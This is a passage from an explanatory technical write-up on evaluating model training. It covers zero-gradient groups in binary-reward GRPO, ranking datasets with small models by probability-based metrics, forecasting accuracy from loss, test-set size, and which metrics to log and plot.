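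*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a controlled comparison, training the language model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K math word problems for 200 steps. In one run with four answers per group, 69% of the 800 logged groups produced no gradient. About 55% of the groups were all failures and 14.5% were all successes. If every problem had a success rate of 25%, only 32% of groups would be unanimous. The actual share was much higher because some problems were very easy for the model and others were very hard.

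Over seven runs, the standard method reached an average test accuracy of 28.4%, barely above the model's 25.5% before this training. Nie and colleagues then replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that every success has an advantage of 1 and every failure has −1. Average accuracy rose to 73.8%, although individual runs ranged from 65% to 90%. Doubling the group size to eight attempts per problem raised the standard method to 81.7% and the fixed reference to 85.8%. The plateau at 28.4% therefore reflected a real lack of improvement, but the same model could learn to score much higher.

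A fixed reference doesn't help with a problem that the model never solves. When every attempt in a group fails, it penalizes them all equally, regardless of which came closest. Nie and colleagues prove that this still raises the success rate p on average, with a strength of (1 − p)^(G−1) times the gradient of p, where G is the number of attempts in the group. But that gradient is p times the average gradient of the log-likelihood of a correct answer, so it shrinks to zero as p does.

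The paper also reports that the model had a success rate of zero on 57.5% of problems at the start of training and 100% on another 22.5%. These figures probably overstate how many problems the model would never or always solve. The paper's averages fit exactly if the estimated rate on every remaining problem was 50%, which is the only rate between 0% and 100% that two attempts per problem can give. With two attempts, a problem with a true success rate of 20% would be recorded as zero 64% of the time.

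Partial credit can also make rewards differ within a group. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a paper on training models to write fast programs for graphics processors, calculates that 61% of groups of eight would be unanimous at a success rate of 6%. It reports that a partial reward for code that compiles raised the usable share of the gradient from near zero to about 44%. The size of that benefit is unclear, because the same calculation implies that 39% of groups were usable without partial credit.

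Partial credit can also make the reward curve misleading. Verma describes models that earn a small reward for putting an answer in the required format and a larger one for answering correctly. If the problems are too hard, the format reward rises to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, so accuracy needs a separate curve.

Reward was zero for several reasons in Verma's runs. One run stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model. In another, on a number puzzle, every attempt hit a limit of 256 tokens before it reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts hit the limit, and the reward reached 2.96 out of a maximum of about 3. A third run trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. About 70% of its steps had zero reward and zero loss, and Verma nearly stopped it, but the model was learning steadily from the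 other 30%.

To tell these cases apart, it helps to record the average reward, the share of groups in which every attempt fails, the share in which every attempt passes, and the share of attempts that run out of space. Verma distinguishes a stalled run, where the attempts within each group have come to receive the same reward, from a saturated one, where rewards still vary within groups but the average is near its ceiling. This test can mislead when rewards are pass-or-fail, because a saturated run can also have many groups with identical rewards. For example, a model that solves every problem 95% of the time will pass all eight attempts in about two thirds of groups of eight. Plotting the all-fail and all-pass shares as separate curves avoids the confusion.

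A quick test before training can prevent a hopeless run. If a model attempts each of 300 randomly chosen problems once and solves none, its average success rate is probably below 1%. At most about 8% of groups of eight attempts would then contain both successes and failures, so an easier starting task, larger groups or partial credit would be worth considering.

### Comparing training recipes

Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so developers train small models and assume that the dataset that works best at small scale will also work best at full size. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 1,050 language models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets, with three random seeds for each combination of size and dataset. They ranked the datasets by the largest models' accuracy on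 ten multiple-choice benchmarks and treated that ranking as the true one.

Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 possible pairs of collections for which the small models' results correctly predicted the winner. Guessing would score 50%, and ranking the collections by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters scored about 80%.

Magnusson and colleagues scored the small models with continuous measures. At most small scales, the average probability of the correct answer was at least as good a guide as accuracy, and it was better on five of the ten benchmarks. Accuracy tended to be the better guide when the small models used more than about a tenth of the target's compute.

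The lack of a threshold can't fully explain why the probability of the correct answer is a better guide than accuracy at small scale. The average margin, in probabilities, is also continuous, but like accuracy it became a good guide only near the target scale. The total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, did about as well as the probability of the correct answer alone. This suggests that the useful information at small scale is how familiar a model is with the kind of text in the benchmark. Magnusson and colleagues also propose this interpretation for the total probability. Small models may differ in that familiarity even when they can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy becomes more informative once they can.

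The change of metric mattered most on tasks that small models almost never solve. On HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% when the researchers ranked the small models by the probability of the correct answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, it stayed near chance unless they also ranked the large models by probability.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to judge in advance whether a metric will be useful for such comparisons. It defines signal as the difference between the highest and lowest scores among a set of models, divided by the mean score, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores. Suppose models trained on different datasets score between 30% and 36%, with a mean of 33%, and a typical model's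 score has a standard deviation of 1 point over its last few checkpoints. The signal is then about 0.18, the noise is about 0.03 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 6.

Across benchmarks, this ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly. Because the signal depends only on the two most extreme models, one unusually bad dataset can inflate it.

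Heineman and colleagues compared the usual score on each benchmark with bits per byte, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower values are better. For example, a 40-byte answer with a probability of 2⁻²⁰ scores 0.5. The table gives some of their results, with the usual score first and bits per byte second. The forecast error is the relative error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score from the results of models with up to 1 billion parameters.

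| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% | 39% → 6% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% | 24% → 1% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% | 8% → 28% |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82% → 83% | 4% → 19% |

Bits per byte raised decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks and reduced forecast error on 73%. The gains were largest on mathematics and programming, where small models rarely produce a correct answer. On SQuAD and Jeopardy, the usual score already had a high ratio, and bits per byte made forecasts much worse.

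Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same metric for the small and large models. The 77% on GSM8K therefore means that bits per byte in small models predicted bits per byte in large ones, not how many problems the large ones solved. Similarly, *DataDecide* found that mathematics became predictable only when probability was also the target. A metric with little noise may still not measure the ability that matters.

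Averaging scores over checkpoints also reduces noise and takes less compute. Across the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points, which could easily reverse a comparison between two similar datasets. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of the final checkpoints for both the small and large models, decision accuracy on the combined score for all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.

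Scoring worked solutions token by token also gives more chances to detect differences between small models. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) fed each model solutions written by a stronger model and recorded 80 statistics about its next-token predictions. On the *DataDecide* models, the best statistic was the share of solution tokens that were among the model's five most probable choices, with more weight on common tokens. When used to predict benchmark accuracy, it gave a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute.

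This statistic also has a threshold, since a token either is or isn't in the top five, but averaging over many tokens smooths out the steps. Patel and colleagues chose it after testing all 80 statistics on the same 25 collections, so it may perform less well on new ones.

### Choosing among models from different families

Loss on general text is a less reliable way to rank models that differ in architecture, training data and later fine-tuning. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The ranking by cross-entropy on ordinary web text had a Spearman correlation of only 0.36 with the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

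They then used accuracy on four benchmarks to choose or combine statistics, and tested the result on the other two. A single statistic computed on worked solutions reached 0.54, a combination of three reached 0.78, and a ranker that learned weights for all 80 reached 0.81. The ranker needs benchmark scores to train on, so it is not a ready-made replacement for loss.

The test also included models used for fitting, because the researchers fitted the ranker on a random 60% of the 18 models and evaluated it on all of them. Models that do well on the four known reasoning benchmarks tend to do well on the other two, so the ranker may partly have learned which models are strong in general. A ranking by average accuracy on the four known benchmarks would be a tougher baseline than the two loss-based ones in the paper.

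Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had similar abilities, which is consistent with the low correlation for general loss because their models shared training data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work and treat pre-training loss as a guide to ability only when the pre-training data stay fixed, even if model size, architecture or tokenizer changes. General loss is thus reasonable for comparing two architectures trained on the same data, but poor for comparing two datasets or two finished models from different developers.

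### Forecasting final accuracy

Forecasts often go through the loss because accuracy in small models may be stuck at its floor. The first step fits a curve that predicts task loss, which is the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, from compute C. The second fits an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues use

L(C) = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, b is the accuracy floor, and L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway through its rise. The constant k sets the steepness and is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls.

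The second step is unreliable when all the small models have accuracies near the floor. Suppose the task loss follows the first formula exactly, and two accuracy curves both rise from 25% to 100%. One has k = −8 and L₀ = 0.8, and the other has k = −4 and L₀ = 0.4.

| Relative compute | Task loss | Accuracy, steeper curve | Accuracy, shallower curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
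| 100 | 0.8 | 62.5% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 87.4% | 48.3% |

The two curves are too close in the first two rows to distinguish with any realistic test set, yet their forecasts for the largest model differ by 39 points. Even a perfect forecast of the loss doesn't help, because we still don't know how loss translates into accuracy.

That translation may not even follow a stable curve. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced where the relation between scores and compute breaks down. They scored models from five families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how strongly the score rose or fell with training compute for each question.

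On ARC Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the listed options, a usual step in multiple-choice scoring, lowered that share to about 40%. Converting the result to accuracy lowered it further.

The large drop comes from a continuous calculation, before any threshold applies, because the score now also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. As in the earlier three-class examples, a correct option with a probability of 0.4 may or may not rank first, depending on how the remaining 0.6 is divided. As models get larger, the probability of the correct option may keep rising while the probability of a particular wrong option rises faster.

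The Brier score also depends on how probability moves among the wrong options, so it doesn't solve the problem. Averaging over questions doesn't reliably solve it either, because accuracy depends on whether any single wrong option has a higher probability than the right one, not on the average probability of the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, but that for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

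In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores closely fit the expected relation with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or had no clear trend. The 39% measures how often the relation fit existing results. Patel and colleagues cite it as a test of extrapolation, but a relation that fits closely can still fail outside the range of the data.

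The set-up also affected the trends. On a question-answering task, which dataset looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one study found a clean trend and another found a curve that changed direction. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend did not show up in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise checking that a trend is predictable for each task and setting before relying on it.

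When loss is plotted against compute, an irregular curve across small models may reflect poor tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate and other settings at each model size. They saw no regular relation between scale and loss when they used the best of four combinations per size, but obtained an accurate one with the best of 256. Good combinations were rarer for the smaller models, with 7.9% coming close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

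Scores on worked solutions may improve forecasts for a single run. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training and predicted its accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1,400,000. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with their statistics, 5.9 with general loss and 5.5 with compute alone. However, their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, its error was 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. All these results come from one run of one model.

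A forecast may not be worth the extra work when choosing between datasets. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at a single size.

### Deciding whether a model is good enough to use

Accuracy is often the right measure for a finished model, because users usually act on its answer and not on its probabilities. If a model sorts letters by department, the share it sorts correctly matters more than its confidence. Strict thresholds are also appropriate when the task requires them. One wrong digit makes an account number useless, so exact match is the right final score, even though it would be a poor way to track the model's progress. If a machine part fits only when its length is within 0.1 millimetres of the target, the metric should use that tolerance.

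Loss or calibration is still needed where decisions depend on the model's confidence, such as when to pass a case to a person. Average accuracy is also too coarse if some mistakes are much more serious than others. It's better then to count each type of mistake separately and weight it by its seriousness.

The test set has to be large enough to show whether the model meets the required accuracy. Suppose an application requires 95% accuracy and a model scores 96%. With 200 test examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 99%, so the model may fall short. With 5,000 examples, it runs from about 95.5% to 96.5%.

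The scoring program needs checking as well. Verma describes a language model that looked broken because it reached its limit of 512 tokens before stating its final answer, and the scoring program took a number from the middle of the working instead. After Verma fixed the test, the model scored 90.5% on 200 problems, compared with 89.5% before training. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so the difference is not good evidence of improvement. Verma recommends having the model put its final answer in a fixed place and comparing answers by value, so that 1/2 and 0.5 both count as correct.

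### What to save and plot

**Per-example margins.** The most useful addition to the average curves is a file with the margin and loss of each example in a fixed test set at every checkpoint. For 10,000 examples and 500 checkpoints, this takes about 40 megabytes. Researchers can later use the file to calculate accuracy, average loss and the loss on any group of examples.

A plot of the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the margins helps explain a jump in accuracy. If the percentiles rise steadily and cross zero at nearly the same time, the threshold has made a gradual change look sudden. If they jump when accuracy does, the outputs themselves changed abruptly. Percentiles can hide changes in a few examples, so plotting some individual margins is also useful. For multiple-choice questions, a suitable margin is the log-likelihood of the right option minus that of the best wrong one. For longer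 written answers, the largest token loss in the reference answer shows whether one difficult token is preventing an exact match.

**Reference lines.** An accuracy plot should have a line at the chance level, with a band for sampling error. For 1,000 four-option questions, that band runs from about 22% to 28%. A loss plot should have a line at the loss from a uniform guess or, if the classes are unequal in size, from always predicting the class frequencies.

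For regression, plotting accuracy at several tolerances shows whether a jump depends on the tolerance chosen, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' tolerance sweep. Tolerances of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 times the typical size of the targets are a reasonable start. Percentiles of the error are better because they don't require choosing one. Accuracy at any tolerance reaches 95% when the 95th percentile of the error falls below that tolerance, so a single curve of the 95th percentile shows when the jump occurs for every tolerance.

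**Frequent checkpoints.** If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a rise that takes 900 steps can look as sudden as one that takes 200. Logarithmic spacing captures early changes efficiently but leaves large gaps later. With 20 checkpoints for each tenfold increase in steps, the last gap before step 1,000,000 is about 109,000 steps. Adding evenly spaced checkpoints can fill these gaps. Researchers can also repeat a run from a checkpoint before a jump and save more often around it.

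**Linear and logarithmic axes.** A logarithmic time axis can make slow late changes look abrupt, while a linear one compresses early changes. In a run of 100,000 steps, the first 1,000 take up only 1% of the width of a linear axis. Plotting the same run both ways shows how long each change took.

The scale of the vertical axis also affects which changes are visible. On a linear axis, a fall in loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 is invisible next to an initial loss of 4. In one grokking run that researchers discussed online, the test loss started to fall at around step 13,000 when plotted on a logarithmic axis, while test accuracy visibly rose only from about step 40,000. A logarithmic axis also helps with success rates close to zero.
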